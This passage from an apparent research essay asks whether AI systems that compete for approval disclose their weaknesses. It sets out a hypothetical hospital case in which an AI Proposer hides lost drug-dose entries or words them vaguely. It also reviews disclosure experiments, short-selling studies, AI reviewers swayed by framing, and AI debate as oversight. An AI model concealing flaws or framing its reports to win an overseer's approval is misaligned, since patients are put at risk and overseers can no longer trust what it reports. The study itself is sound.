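The agent can't get the safe project's payoff of 4. If the observer expects the safe project, she assumes a result of 4 whenever the agent shows nothing. The agent could then secretly choose the risky project, which yields 6 or 0 with equal chance, and show the result only if it is 6. Suppose he gets evidence half of the time. Without evidence, the observer believes 4. With evidence, he either shows a 6 or hides a 0 and the observer believes 4, which averages 5. Overall he gets 4.5, more than the 4 he would get from the safe project. The observer anticipates this and stops expecting the safe project, so the agent chooses the risky one and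 receives only its average value of 3.

The agent's incentive changes if there is also a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project and who gets evidence half the time, independently of the agent. The challenger will show a 0 and hide a 6. This lowers the agent's average from secretly switching to the risky project from 4.5 to 3.5, so he does better to stay with the safe one. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the agent chooses the best project whenever he and the challenger are equally likely to have evidence.

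A challenger who knows more than the agent causes the opposite problem. In another of their examples, only the challenger ever has evidence, and always has it. One project yields 1 or 3 and the other yields 0 or 100, with equal chances. If the observer expects the first project, he takes the challenger's silence to mean a result of 3. If the agent secretly switched to the second, the challenger would reveal a result of 0 but hide a result of 100, and the agent would get credit for only 3. So he stays with the first project, which is worth 2 on average, though the second is worth 50. He might choose the second if the observer expected him to, but nothing guarantees it.

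The relative abilities of the Proposer and the Rival probably affect which plans the director sees. If the Proposer can run private rehearsals that the Rival can't check, it can report only the spectacular results, so it has a reason to favour plans with a small chance of producing them. If the Rival is much better at finding flaws than the Proposer is at proving strengths, the Proposer will prefer plans that are hard to criticise. The three-month move, one ward at a time, might win for that reason even if a one-night switch with a paper record would be safer for patients.

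Several assumptions limit the comparison. In the model, the observer doesn't see which project the agent chose, whereas the director reads the Proposer's plan. But if she can't tell from the text how risky the plan is, she may be in much the same position as the observer. A rehearsal on copied data is also weaker than the conclusive evidence in the model. The agent's reward can depend on the real outcome, and the more it does, the less he can lose in the worst case by choosing badly. If developers train a system on the director's approval and never check what happened to the patients, it is close to the worst case, because only her belief affects its reward.

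Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that giving more evidence to whichever side has less improves the worst-case outcome. At the hospital, that side is the Rival, and if it had the rehearsal log, it could point out the lost entries itself. This would increase the exposure probability in the first calculation and discourage the Proposer from gambling on a plan that looks good only in its best rehearsals. The threat might also make the Proposer disclose the entries first, depending on how closely it follows its incentives. Even people and companies, which have far more to lose from exposure, may not follow theirs as closely as these models assume.

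## Does the threat of exposure make people and companies disclose more?

Economists have tested the unravelling argument by paying students to play a game in which one player can hide a number and another has to guess it. Researchers can see exactly what each player knew and chose to hide, but most of these games have no critic. In stock markets, some investors act as critics because they make money when a company's hidden troubles come out. In 2005 the American market regulator made these investors' work easier at about a third of large companies, chosen in a way unrelated to how open they were. This gives a rough test of whether companies disclose more when exposure is more likely.

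### What people hide when nobody can expose them

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran a simple version of the game with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, over 45 rounds. In each round a computer gave one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. We can think of the number as the quality of a plan, where a 5 is a sound plan and a 1 is a plan that loses drug doses.

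Senders reported over 90 per cent of the 4s and 5s, over 80 per cent of the 3s, 44.5 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s. If receivers had treated silence as the worst possible news, senders would have had a reason to report every number except perhaps a 1.

Receivers were too trusting when senders hid their numbers. Without feedback from earlier rounds, they guessed about 2.25 on average, higher than the numbers senders were hiding. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, they guessed 3.4 after silence when the true average was 2.6. They still lost money through poor guesses when the stakes were multiplied by ten.

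Senders seem to have understood this, since they predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average. A sender with a 2 earned 17 points if the receiver guessed 2 but 38 points if the receiver guessed 2.5, so hiding a 2 was usually the better choice. In some sessions people switched between the two roles, and they were still shrewd as senders and too trusting as receivers. Similarly, the hospital's director might know that she would play down a flaw in her own proposal and still not suspect that the Proposer had done so.

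Individual receivers also differed widely from the average. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most came out close to one extreme or the other, drawing either nearly the right conclusion from silence or almost no conclusion at all. A Proposer that writes for many directors would meet both kinds, and its gain from silence would depend on how many there were of each.

Feedback helped players learn. When they were told the hidden number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to about 1.9, and senders gradually moved towards reporting all but the worst numbers. When they got only a summary of everyone's behaviour at the end, they learned much more slowly. Jin and colleagues point out that people who buy a house or a car get little feedback of this kind because they buy so rarely. The director is in a similar position, since she may choose a records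 system only once in her career and will never find out what was hidden in a plan she rejects.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried two other ways to make receivers more sceptical. In one version, pairs of receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing separately. In another, the instructions described the number as a restaurant's hygiene rating, so that players could draw on their experience of restaurants that don't display one. Neither detectably changed the guesses. A colleague's second opinion may therefore not protect the director, at least if the colleague has the same blind spot.

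Their senders also hid too often, since those with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more. The senders in the earlier study had, on average, judged this correctly. So we can't assume that people will disclose as soon as it pays to do so, even in a simple game that they play 30 times.

### Competing to be chosen

The Proposer also has a competitor, and competition can reward disclosure even if nobody exposes anything. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) tested this with 173 people. In the baseline, one sender faced one receiver, much as in the earlier game. In the competitive version, two senders each got their own number and decided separately whether to reveal it. The receiver saw both decisions, guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then selected that sender three times out of four, and the sender it did not select earned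 nothing for the round.

| Sender's number | Revealed with one sender | Revealed with two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |

The increases for 2, 3 and 4 are statistically significant. Competition had the most effect on the numbers senders were undecided about and hardly any on the worst number, 1, which they still hid more than nine times out of ten. If the lost drug doses make the one-night switch equivalent to a 1, this experiment gives little reason to expect that a competitor's presence alone would lead its proposer to disclose them.

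Receivers did no better at interpreting silence. They guessed about 2.2 when a competing sender said nothing and 2.3 in the baseline, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the numbers that competing senders hid were lower, averaging 1.6 against 1.9, so receivers overestimated them by more. Receivers still earned more overall because they saw more of the numbers. According to Sheth, an earlier auction experiment found that competition between sellers increased disclosure without making buyers better off, since buyers did not lower their bids enough when sellers showed them only selected evidence.

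The senders in this experiment couldn't expose each other, because neither knew the other's number and each could reveal only its own. They competed to be chosen by the receiver, whose choices gave them a reason to disclose. When one sender revealed a 2 and the other revealed nothing, the receiver preferred the one that had revealed the 2 in 74 of 78 cases.

That preference came largely from the payment rules. Receivers earned money for accurate guesses, so a sender with a known 2 was worth more to them than a silent sender who might have had a 4. The director instead wants the records to arrive safely, so she will prefer a plan that loses one entry in 200 to a plan that mentions no losses only if she suspects the second plan of hiding something at least as bad. Since people in these games were slow to suspect silence, the experiment may exaggerate how much competition of this kind would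 encourage an AI system to disclose.

### Rivals who can only interfere

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Local Market Structure* (Brocas, Carrillo and Wilkie, 2011) models media outlets that support opposing candidates. The study was written for the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. One of its models concerns disclosure "under the threat of sabotage", where sabotage means confusing the public about something an opponent has revealed. An outlet can't reveal what its opponent has kept back, so the threat is to outlets that disclose, whereas at the hospital a Rival threatens a Proposer that stays silent.

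In the experiment on this model, 24 students played 45 rounds in changing groups of three. Two players in each group saw the same number between 0 and 100. One earned more if the third player guessed high, and the other earned more if she guessed low. The third player saw the number only if both of the others let it through. If either blocked it, she did not learn which one had.

| Cost of blocking | Predicted rounds in which the number got through (of 120) | Actual rounds |
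|---|---|---|
| Free for both players | 0 | 12 |
| 40 points for one player | 55 | 41 |
| 40 points for both players | 92 | 75 |

These players were equally well informed and wanted opposite things, which are two of the conditions under which Milgrom and Roberts expect competition to bring out the truth. But they could suppress evidence and not add it, and when suppressing it was free, the third player learned almost nothing. Something similar could happen at the hospital if the Proposer's rehearsal had gone well. If a Rival could persuade the director to distrust rehearsal logs in general, the Proposer would have no reason to attach one, and the director would lose good evidence as well as bad.

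The players also responded mainly to their own costs, blocking the number less often when blocking became expensive for them, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a player will block less when blocking becomes expensive for the opponent, because silence is then stronger evidence of the player's own motives, but the experiment detected no such effect. People seem to understand a direct penalty for concealment more easily than a change in somebody else's incentives.

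In a second experiment, with 29 students, several players on each side held the same information and earned a bonus when the guesser chose to look at their message. Brocas and colleagues report that guessers learned to avoid players who withheld information, and that more information reached the guessers with four senders than with two, and still more with six. They attribute this to competition between senders on the same side. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a second system that also recommended a one-night switch and tried to win the director's attention by giving more information about it. The evidence is thin, because there were only five groups and the guesser made many elementary mistakes in two of them.

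### Critics who profit from bad news

None of these games includes a player who can find out what another has hidden and reveal it. Investors called *short sellers* come closer to that role. A short seller borrows shares in a company, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. Selling at $50 and buying back at $40 earns the short seller $10 per share, minus the cost of borrowing. A short seller therefore has a reason to discover bad news about a company before other investors do, and then to tell them.

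Short sellers can expose a company without publishing anything, because their selling pushes the price down and other investors treat a rise in short selling as a warning. *Short Selling and Firms' Disclosure of Bad News* (Clinch, Li and Zhang, 2019) cites research finding that companies' financial misconduct came to light about eight months earlier when short sellers had been unusually active.

For decades American stock exchanges limited short selling while a share's price was falling, to stop traders from driving prices down. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, decided to test whether these limits were useful. Under a rule called Regulation SHO, it ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large American companies, by how heavily they were traded on each exchange, and picked every third one. It published the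 list of 986 pilot stocks in July 2004, lifted the limits on those stocks in May 2005, and lifted the limits for all companies in the summer of 2007.

Because the SEC chose the stocks by rank, pilot companies should have been much like the rest before the pilot. Researchers can therefore compare how much each group's behaviour changed, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Anything that affected all companies, such as a change in the economy, should cancel out.

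Short selling rose only moderately. Clinch and colleagues cite one study that found about 8 per cent more short sales in pilot stocks when the limits ended, and another that found a 19 per cent rise in the number of shares sold short around the announcement. Executives seem to have noticed, since 85 per cent of those in a 2008 New York Stock Exchange survey wanted the limits back. But companies outside the pilot had short sellers too, so the experiment shows only what happens when critics find it somewhat easier to operate. This is a weaker test than comparing a Proposer that has a Rival with one that has none.

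### More warnings or vaguer ones

Researchers studying how the pilot affected candour looked mainly at *management forecasts*, in which a company predicts its own earnings, usually for the current quarter. A forecast is bad news if it is lower than financial analysts expected. American companies can choose whether to make such forecasts, and so whether to warn investors.

Clinch and colleagues expected companies in the pilot to issue more warnings of bad news. If short sellers have already pushed the price down, a company gains less by hiding bad news and will struggle to claim later that it didn't know. They studied 2,807 companies, 919 of them in the pilot. Before the pilot, companies in both groups issued a bad-news forecast in about 18 per cent of quarters. During it, pilot companies became about 5 per cent more likely than the others to issue one, and they issued these forecasts almost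 two days earlier. They also published their quarterly results about a fifth of a day earlier.

The extra warnings were mostly mild. When the researchers divided bad-news forecasts by how far they fell below expectations, the milder half increased clearly and the more severe half did not increase significantly. They suggest that companies were already disclosing severe bad news because shareholders sue companies that surprise them with it. They also found significant effects only in industries where such lawsuits are common, and only among companies that had made more than three forecasts before the pilot.

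These contrasts are uncertain. The estimates are 0.19 for milder news and 0.06 for severe news, but both are imprecise, and by a rough calculation they differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The same is true of the gap between industries with many lawsuits and those with few. The study detects the effect in some groups but doesn't show that it is absent from the others.

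If the pattern is real, it is a mixed result for the hospital. The threat of short sellers mainly led companies to disclose news they were undecided about sharing, as competition did in Sheth's game. Companies disclosed the most serious news because of lawsuits, and an AI system has no shareholders to sue it. A slightly stronger critic might therefore get the Proposer to mention the half-day of training sooner, but still not get it to mention the lost entries.

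Li and Zhang (2014), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, expected the opposite. They reasoned that short sellers make a company's share price fall further when the company announces bad news, which gives managers a reason to soften the announcement. They first confirmed that during the pilot the share prices of pilot companies reacted more strongly to bad-news forecasts, but not to good-news ones.

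They then measured how precise the forecasts were. A company can predict a single figure, such as 30 cents a share, or a range, such as 24 to 34 cents, and investors react less to a wide range. In a sample of 346 pilot companies and 711 others, the pilot companies' bad-news forecasts became about 17 per cent less precise relative to the others'. The precision of their good-news forecasts did not change significantly, and neither did the number of forecasts of either kind.

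The annual reports of pilot companies with weak results also became harder to read. Li and Zhang used the Fog Index, which rises with sentence length and syllables per word, and found that it rose by 3.2 per cent relative to other weak performers. The reports' file sizes grew by 13.3 per cent. Li and Zhang treat this part of their work as exploratory, partly because specialists disagree about how to measure the readability of financial reports.

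The pilot companies' forecasts did not become significantly less accurate or more biased. Managers apparently still gave the warning but worded it more vaguely, much as the Proposer does in its sentence about double-checking. Li and Zhang think managers have more freedom over how they word bad news than over whether they release it, because investors and courts punish silence more readily than vagueness.

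Other details in the study fit this explanation. Precision fell more at companies where the finance chief's stock options were more sensitive to the share price. Most of the drop came in the second year of the pilot, and it was larger where industry competitors had already become vaguer. Managers may have learned from one another that vagueness worked. AI systems could learn the same habit without copying competitors if vague admissions won approval more often than precise ones during training.

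Clinch and colleagues describe an unpublished 2014 paper by Chen, Cheng, Luo and Yue, who argued that a company can drive short sellers away by announcing good news, since a rising price costs them money. Chen and colleagues reported that pilot companies issued more good-news forecasts but did not change how often they issued bad-news ones. A Proposer that responded to the threat of a Rival in this way would add arguments for the one-night switch and leave its account of the risks unchanged.

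### Why the three studies disagree

All three teams used the same pilot, but two reached nearly opposite conclusions about bad news. Clinch and colleagues tried to find out why by repeating those two teams' choices of sample and method.

The disagreement over how often companies issued warnings came mostly from one variable. Some companies forecast earnings every quarter and others almost never do, so Clinch and colleagues adjusted for whether a company had made a forecast in the previous quarter. With that adjustment, they found that the pilot made bad-news forecasts more frequent. Without it, as in the other two studies, the effect was not statistically significant. In a perfectly random experiment, an adjustment like this should make an estimate more precise without changing it much. The researchers take the adjustment's importance as a sign that pilot and other companies were not fully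 alike in the data they analysed.

The disagreement over vagueness came from how the researchers treated the nine months between the SEC's announcement of the list and the start of the pilot. Li and Zhang counted those months as part of the period before the experiment. Clinch and colleagues excluded them, because short sellers had already begun to respond, and found no significant change in how precise the forecasts were. When they counted the nine months as part of the earlier period, the loss of precision reappeared.

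This casts some doubt on the finding about vagueness. If pilot companies had started making their forecasts vaguer as soon as the SEC published the list, counting those months as "before" should have hidden some of the effect. Instead, the effect appeared only when the researchers included those months. One possible reason is that pilot companies' forecasts were unusually precise during the nine months and later returned to normal. If so, the pilot may not have made them vaguer at all.

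| Finding about pilot companies | Reported by | What happened when researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| More bad-news forecasts | Clinch and colleagues | The other two teams found no change, and the effect depends on adjusting for past forecasting |
| Earlier bad-news forecasts | Clinch and colleagues | Held with and without that adjustment, in the same team's data |
| Vaguer bad-news forecasts | Li and Zhang | Clinch and colleagues found it only when they counted the nine months after the announcement as "before" |
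| Harder annual reports from weak performers | Li and Zhang | Clinch and colleagues report no check |
| More good-news forecasts | Chen and colleagues | Neither of the other teams found an increase |

The conclusions could both be true, because a company could issue more warnings and issue them sooner, but make each one vaguer. Clinch and colleagues classified a range as bad news if its midpoint was below what analysts expected, so they counted a vague warning the same as an exact one. Counting the risks that AI proposers mention would have the same problem.

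The two teams also had different ideas about what a critic does, and both could be right. A critic who may discover hidden bad news makes concealment more costly, which should lead to more disclosure, while a critic who seizes on announced bad news makes disclosure more costly, which should lead to less of it or to vaguer wording. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, the effect of a second informed party likewise depended on whether concealing or disclosing was costly. Short sellers can raise both costs at once, and which effect is larger may vary by company.

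### One experiment, many papers

Many researchers have studied the pilot. The papers by Clinch and colleagues and by Li and Zhang cite others that use it to explain companies' earnings manipulation, investment, innovation, executive pay and audit fees, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts.

Each new study that uses the pilot makes the whole collection of studies harder to trust. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. If 20 teams ran independent tests on outcomes that the pilot had not affected, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would find an "effect". Journals would be more likely to publish a significant result than the others, so readers can't tell how many tests there were. Heath and colleagues make this objection in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023), and find that many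 published results from the pilot stop being significant after a correction for repeated testing. Black and colleagues have also reanalysed the pilot and questioned other researchers' results from it.

The findings about disclosure are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, a test statistic of 1.96. The three main results in Clinch and colleagues had test statistics of 2.31 for the frequency of bad-news forecasts, 1.86 for their timing and 2.04 for the timing of quarterly results. A simple correction for only five tests would raise the threshold to about 2.58, and all three would miss it.

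Clinch and colleagues checked their results against chance by randomly assigning a third of companies to an imaginary pilot and repeating their analysis, 5,000 times in all. The real estimate for the frequency of bad-news forecasts was larger than about 90 per cent of the imaginary ones. They treat this as evidence against chance, but it means that about one imaginary pilot in ten produced an effect at least as large when nothing had happened to the companies in it. For the timing of forecasts, the proportion was about one in 20.

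The results after the pilot raise another doubt. Once the SEC lifted the limits for every company, any difference the pilot had caused should have faded, because both groups faced the same rules. The estimated difference in the frequency of bad-news forecasts was 0.11 during the pilot and 0.10 afterwards. Clinch and colleagues stress that the later figure is not statistically significant. But it is almost as large as the earlier one, as we would expect if the pilot companies had differed from the others for some unrelated reason. However, the companies outside the pilot may have been slow to adjust, and a financial crisis began soon afterwards, so the comparison is inconclusive.

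Heavy reuse of the pilot also makes it harder to tell why companies changed what they disclosed. If the pilot altered how companies paid their executives or raised money, those changes might have affected disclosure even if nobody feared exposure. Li and Zhang's results held when they adjusted for executives' stock options, investment and borrowing. Clinch and colleagues' results held among companies that issued no new shares. These checks can't rule out side effects that nobody has thought of.

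### From share prices to a hospital plan

Even if every finding held up, the evidence from companies would probably overstate how readily the Proposer would disclose, because the Proposer has more to gain from silence. A company that says nothing about a bad quarter has to publish the results a few weeks later, so silence only delays the news. At the hospital, the lost entries may not come out before the director chooses, and may not come out afterwards unless somebody traces a repeated dose of morphine back to the switch.

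Short sellers lose money if they bet against a sound company, so other investors have some reason to take their trades seriously. A Rival that raises a false alarm about the one-night switch, however, may lose nothing, so the director has less reason to believe it when the alarm is real.

Li and Zhang's study is most useful for suggesting a reaction that the earlier calculation left out. That calculation gave the Proposer a 60 per cent chance of approval after substantive disclosure, whatever the Rival did. But the pilot companies' share prices fell further on bad news that the companies had announced themselves. A Rival could provoke a similar reaction by quoting the Proposer's figure of one in 200 and dwelling on the patient who gets a second dose. If that reduced the chance of approval from 60 to 50 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, favourable framing would serve the Proposer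 better than substantive disclosure unless exposure were certain.

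## Does admitting a weakness sway the judges of AI proposals?

The jurors, students and investors described so far were people judging other people or companies. The hospital's director might instead have an AI model score both plans, or she might read them herself, knowing that AI systems wrote them.

An admission could mislead the Judge in two ways. Suppose the one-night plan admits that staff will need half a day of training and the hospital will have to pay some overtime. A Judge looking for problems might list these two and stop before finding the lost entries. Or the Judge might decide that the Proposer is honest in general and check the rest of the plan less carefully. Doubting the Proposer's motives protects the Judge only against the second mistake, because a suspicious Judge can still limit its search to the weaknesses the Proposer listed.

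### Reviewers that repeat the authors

Scientific peer review resembles the hospital's situation. Researchers submit a paper, often with a section on its limitations, and reviewers advise a conference on whether to accept it. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares reviews by people with reviews by OpenAI's model GPT-4o for 500 papers whose authors had stated limitations. The papers had been submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews.

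To measure how closely a review followed the authors' own list of limitations, the researchers used a language model to reduce the text to its main criticisms. The model then paired similar points and rated each pair from 5 to 10, and the researchers counted only pairs rated 7 or higher as matches. The overlap is the number of matches divided by the number of points in one of the two texts. By this measure, the AI reviews matched the limitations the authors listed 4.5 times as closely as the human reviews did. Three other language models also repeated those limitations more than human reviewers did.

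One of their examples is a paper about improving language models by adding random noise during training. The researchers admitted that they had relied mainly on one automated test, had not tried the largest models on a range of data, had not tuned the settings for most runs, and did not fully understand why the method worked. The AI review listed the same four weaknesses.

The prompt may explain part of this, because it asked for exactly four reasons to reject the paper, and the authors' list could supply all four. Human reviewers had no such quota, and they may see little point in repeating what the authors have already admitted. So the figure of 4.5 shows that the AI reviewers relied on the authors' list, but it doesn't show that they would have found other flaws without it.

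Ye and colleagues suggest that authors could exploit this habit by disclosing a weakness that is easy to fix, such as a missing experiment, then running the experiment while they wait for the reviews and presenting it in their reply. But the researchers inferred this advantage from the overlap and did not measure it. In other experiments they used a model they had trained to turn a written review into a rating from 1 to 10, but they reported no comparison of ratings with and without the admissions. The admissions may have hurt the authors, since the AI reviews repeated them as reasons for rejection. In another example, the authors named a harder kind of noise as a subject for future work, and the AI review criticised them for not having studied it.

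Another of their experiments suggests that AI reviewers may not penalize omissions much. When three AI review systems received only a paper's title, abstract and introduction, one system's average rating fell from 5.34 to 5.11, and another's from 5.82 to 5.76. Unravelling depends on a Judge who treats missing evidence as a bad sign, and these systems hardly lowered their ratings when most of the paper was missing. Newer models may do better.

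A Judge who considers only the limitations that authors list can miss many others. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, collected 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference, along with their public reviews. On average, a paper stated six or seven limitations, and its reviewers raised another 10 to 12. The authors therefore listed a little over a third of all the limitations mentioned, although some of the reviewers' complaints were probably minor or mistaken.

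Al Azher and colleagues also note that language models asked for a paper's weaknesses usually repeat the ones its authors stated, and that many authors disclose only partial or trivial ones. They split the review among several copies of a model, giving each a different job, such as extracting the stated limitations or looking for unstated ones. With GPT-4o mini, they report that this covered 15.51 per cent more of the known limitations than a single request did.

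### What changes an AI judge's score

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), an AI system revised more than 500 recent papers in response to comments from AI reviewers. It could change a paper's presentation, but not its methods, data or results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. The system kept the best of several versions, which favours lucky scores, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

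Some of the revisions removed passages in which authors criticized their own work. Of these, 40.0 per cent produced a new best version, against 30.8 per cent of all revisions. This suggests that self-criticism hurts an author with an AI reviewer. However, each revision could combine several changes, so nobody can say how much removing the self-criticism contributed.

Emphasizing strengths was safer than playing down weaknesses. The reviewers saw greater strengths after 86.1 per cent of revisions, but judged the weaknesses more severe after 31.6 per cent. About one in six of the revisions that raised the overall score also drew harsher criticism. A director who looked only at an AI reviewer's score could therefore miss a problem that the reviewer had described in its comments.

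One case comes closest to showing that admitting a weakness can sway a reviewer. The reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and listed six weaknesses. The revised paper scored 6, although its evidence was the same. The new review omitted three of the original weaknesses and described the other three more mildly. It also added two criticisms, both of which followed limitations that the revised paper admitted. Yang and colleagues conclude that the admissions steered the reviewer away from the original problems. This is plausible, but the case involves only one paper, and the revision also changed other passages.

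When a paper's weaknesses were concrete gaps in its experiments, the reviewers' scores rose only for a while, then levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5. An AI Judge might therefore still give weight to the problem of lost drug doses if the plan mentioned it. But anyone who read these papers closely could see the gaps, whereas the figure of one in 200 appears only in the rehearsal log.

A change of tone can also affect an AI judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models on answers that contained expressions of confidence or doubt, and all five were affected. The more capable models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o was vulnerable to expressions of doubt when it judged answers to questions. Such expressions show how sure the writer claims to be without identifying a flaw. The Proposer's phrase "may wish to double-check" does much the same,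 so an AI Judge might react to it without learning what is wrong with the plan.

Developers can also tell an AI judge to reward candour. In *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, one prompt states that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. It also encourages the model to consider whether the authors have left out any critical points. A model that followed only the first instruction could reward a Proposer for admitting just the half-day of training.

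### People judging debates between AI systems

Two studies from October 2026 tested how people judge AI systems that argue against each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people and eight language models judge debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In another condition, a single AI system argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it.

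The researchers varied the number of advocates, the number of judges and what the judges believed beforehand. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. After a debate, the proportion of people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. After hearing a single advocate, it changed from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change.

The table gives the results for people and for some of the AI judges. These AI judges received no instructions about what to believe.

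| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers told the judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, their accuracy before the debate fell to about 50 per cent. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, but did not significantly help the other three commercial models.

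The human result is encouraging but modest. The group began below 50 per cent, so a debate that merely confused people into guessing would also have raised its accuracy. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, and by a rough calculation, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing in a group of that size. On this evidence, the Rival's 0.8 chance of being believed in an earlier example may be too high, although the director, unlike many of these judges, does not start with a false belief.

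Combining several people's votes after a debate raised the accuracy of group decisions from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and counting confident votes more heavily raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate before voting did not help. Montero and Sheth likewise found that letting players of the disclosure game talk to each other did not help.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style of argument could sway people when the evidence stayed the same. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: placing information to anchor later judgements, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or writing at greater length.

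Together, these techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Individual estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The experiment included only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary attempt at persuasion would probably have a smaller effect. Training a system on approval would also select for the techniques that worked.

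None of the techniques resembles disclosing a weakness first. Anchoring comes closest because it also depends on order, but an anchoring debater leads with something that helps its own side. Both studies' instructions also discouraged admissions. The detective debaters opened with facts that favoured their side, while Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning to keep the two sides from drifting towards agreement. These experiments can therefore show whether a Judge benefits from hearing a Rival, but not how a Judge reacts when a Proposer concedes a point.

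Speaking order did seem to matter in the detective debates, where people were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the gap may come from differences between the stories, because Liu and colleagues used only four and kept the same speaking order within each one. The result therefore doesn't show that a Proposer should always give its account early.

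Only 30 per cent of people correctly identified which side had used a technique. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, while everyone else chose it 63 per cent of the time. This fits the finding that revealing bad news first no longer works once somebody exposes the tactic. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

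### People told what an AI system gets wrong

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how learning about an AI system's weakness changes people's trust in it. In their study, 418 people in Britain saw 15 predictions by a system that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Before the task, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one group saw no examples.

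The people who received the explanation scored higher than the others on a check of whether they had noticed the limitation, so the explanation got through. Their trust in individual predictions differed from that of the group with the least information, but the researchers describe the differences as inconsistent. Overall trust in the system did not differ once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, such as how readily they trust AI in general. The questionnaire for overall trust covers integrity and transparency as well as ability, so it should have had some chance of detecting a general gain in trust from admitting a limitation.

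The predictions people happened to see mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the system's actual performance. Adding what people had learned beforehand accounted for only about three percentage points more. People's judgement did not improve over the 15 trials.

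Ventura and colleagues wrote the disclosure themselves, and their system was not competing for anyone's approval. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on it. Still, their result contrasts with that of the students who trusted the politician Brian more for confessing. People may give a machine less credit for an admission because they do not think it had to overcome a temptation to lie, but none of these experiments tests that.

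### Narrowed attention or misplaced trust

The evidence better supports the worry that an admission narrows the Judge's attention than the worry that it earns general trust, and nearly all of that support concerns AI judges. They repeat the weaknesses that authors admit, and in the case Yang and colleagues describe, the admitted weaknesses appeared in the review while older, more serious ones disappeared. Removing self-criticism tended to go with higher scores, whereas we would expect lower scores if AI judges rewarded candour. Neither worry has clear support when people judge AI systems, though people do seem to trust other people more for confessing.

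If this is right, an AI Judge gives the Proposer a reason to choose its admissions carefully. If the Proposer admitted that the second copy loses one entry in 200, the Judge would probably cite that as its first reason to reject the plan. The Judge would also cite an admission about training, but that admission would do little harm and might take the place of something worse. The Proposer therefore has more reason to frame its plan favourably than it would if the Judge gave credit for every admission.

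An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could give judges the hospital plan with a mistake in its cost estimate that careful reading would reveal. Some judges would read the plan alone, others would also read the Proposer's admission about training, and the rest would read the same point in a note from an independent auditor. If the admission makes judges trust the Proposer more, they should overlook the mistake more often only when the Proposer raises the point. If it narrows their attention to the flaws they are given, they should also overlook the mistake more often after the auditor's note.

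The auditor's version matters because a Rival also gives the Judge a list of flaws. If any such list narrows the Judge's attention, a Rival that complained about the overtime bill could distract the Judge from the lost entries as effectively as the Proposer could, without meaning to help the Proposer.

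## Do AI systems disclose weaknesses when they compete to persuade?

A brief search in early December 2026 found no published experiment that counts how often an AI system volunteers a known flaw when a rival could expose it. In the closest experiments, language models sell products or haggle over prices, and they have information that would be useful to the other side and that nobody else can reveal.

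### Sellers who know the defects

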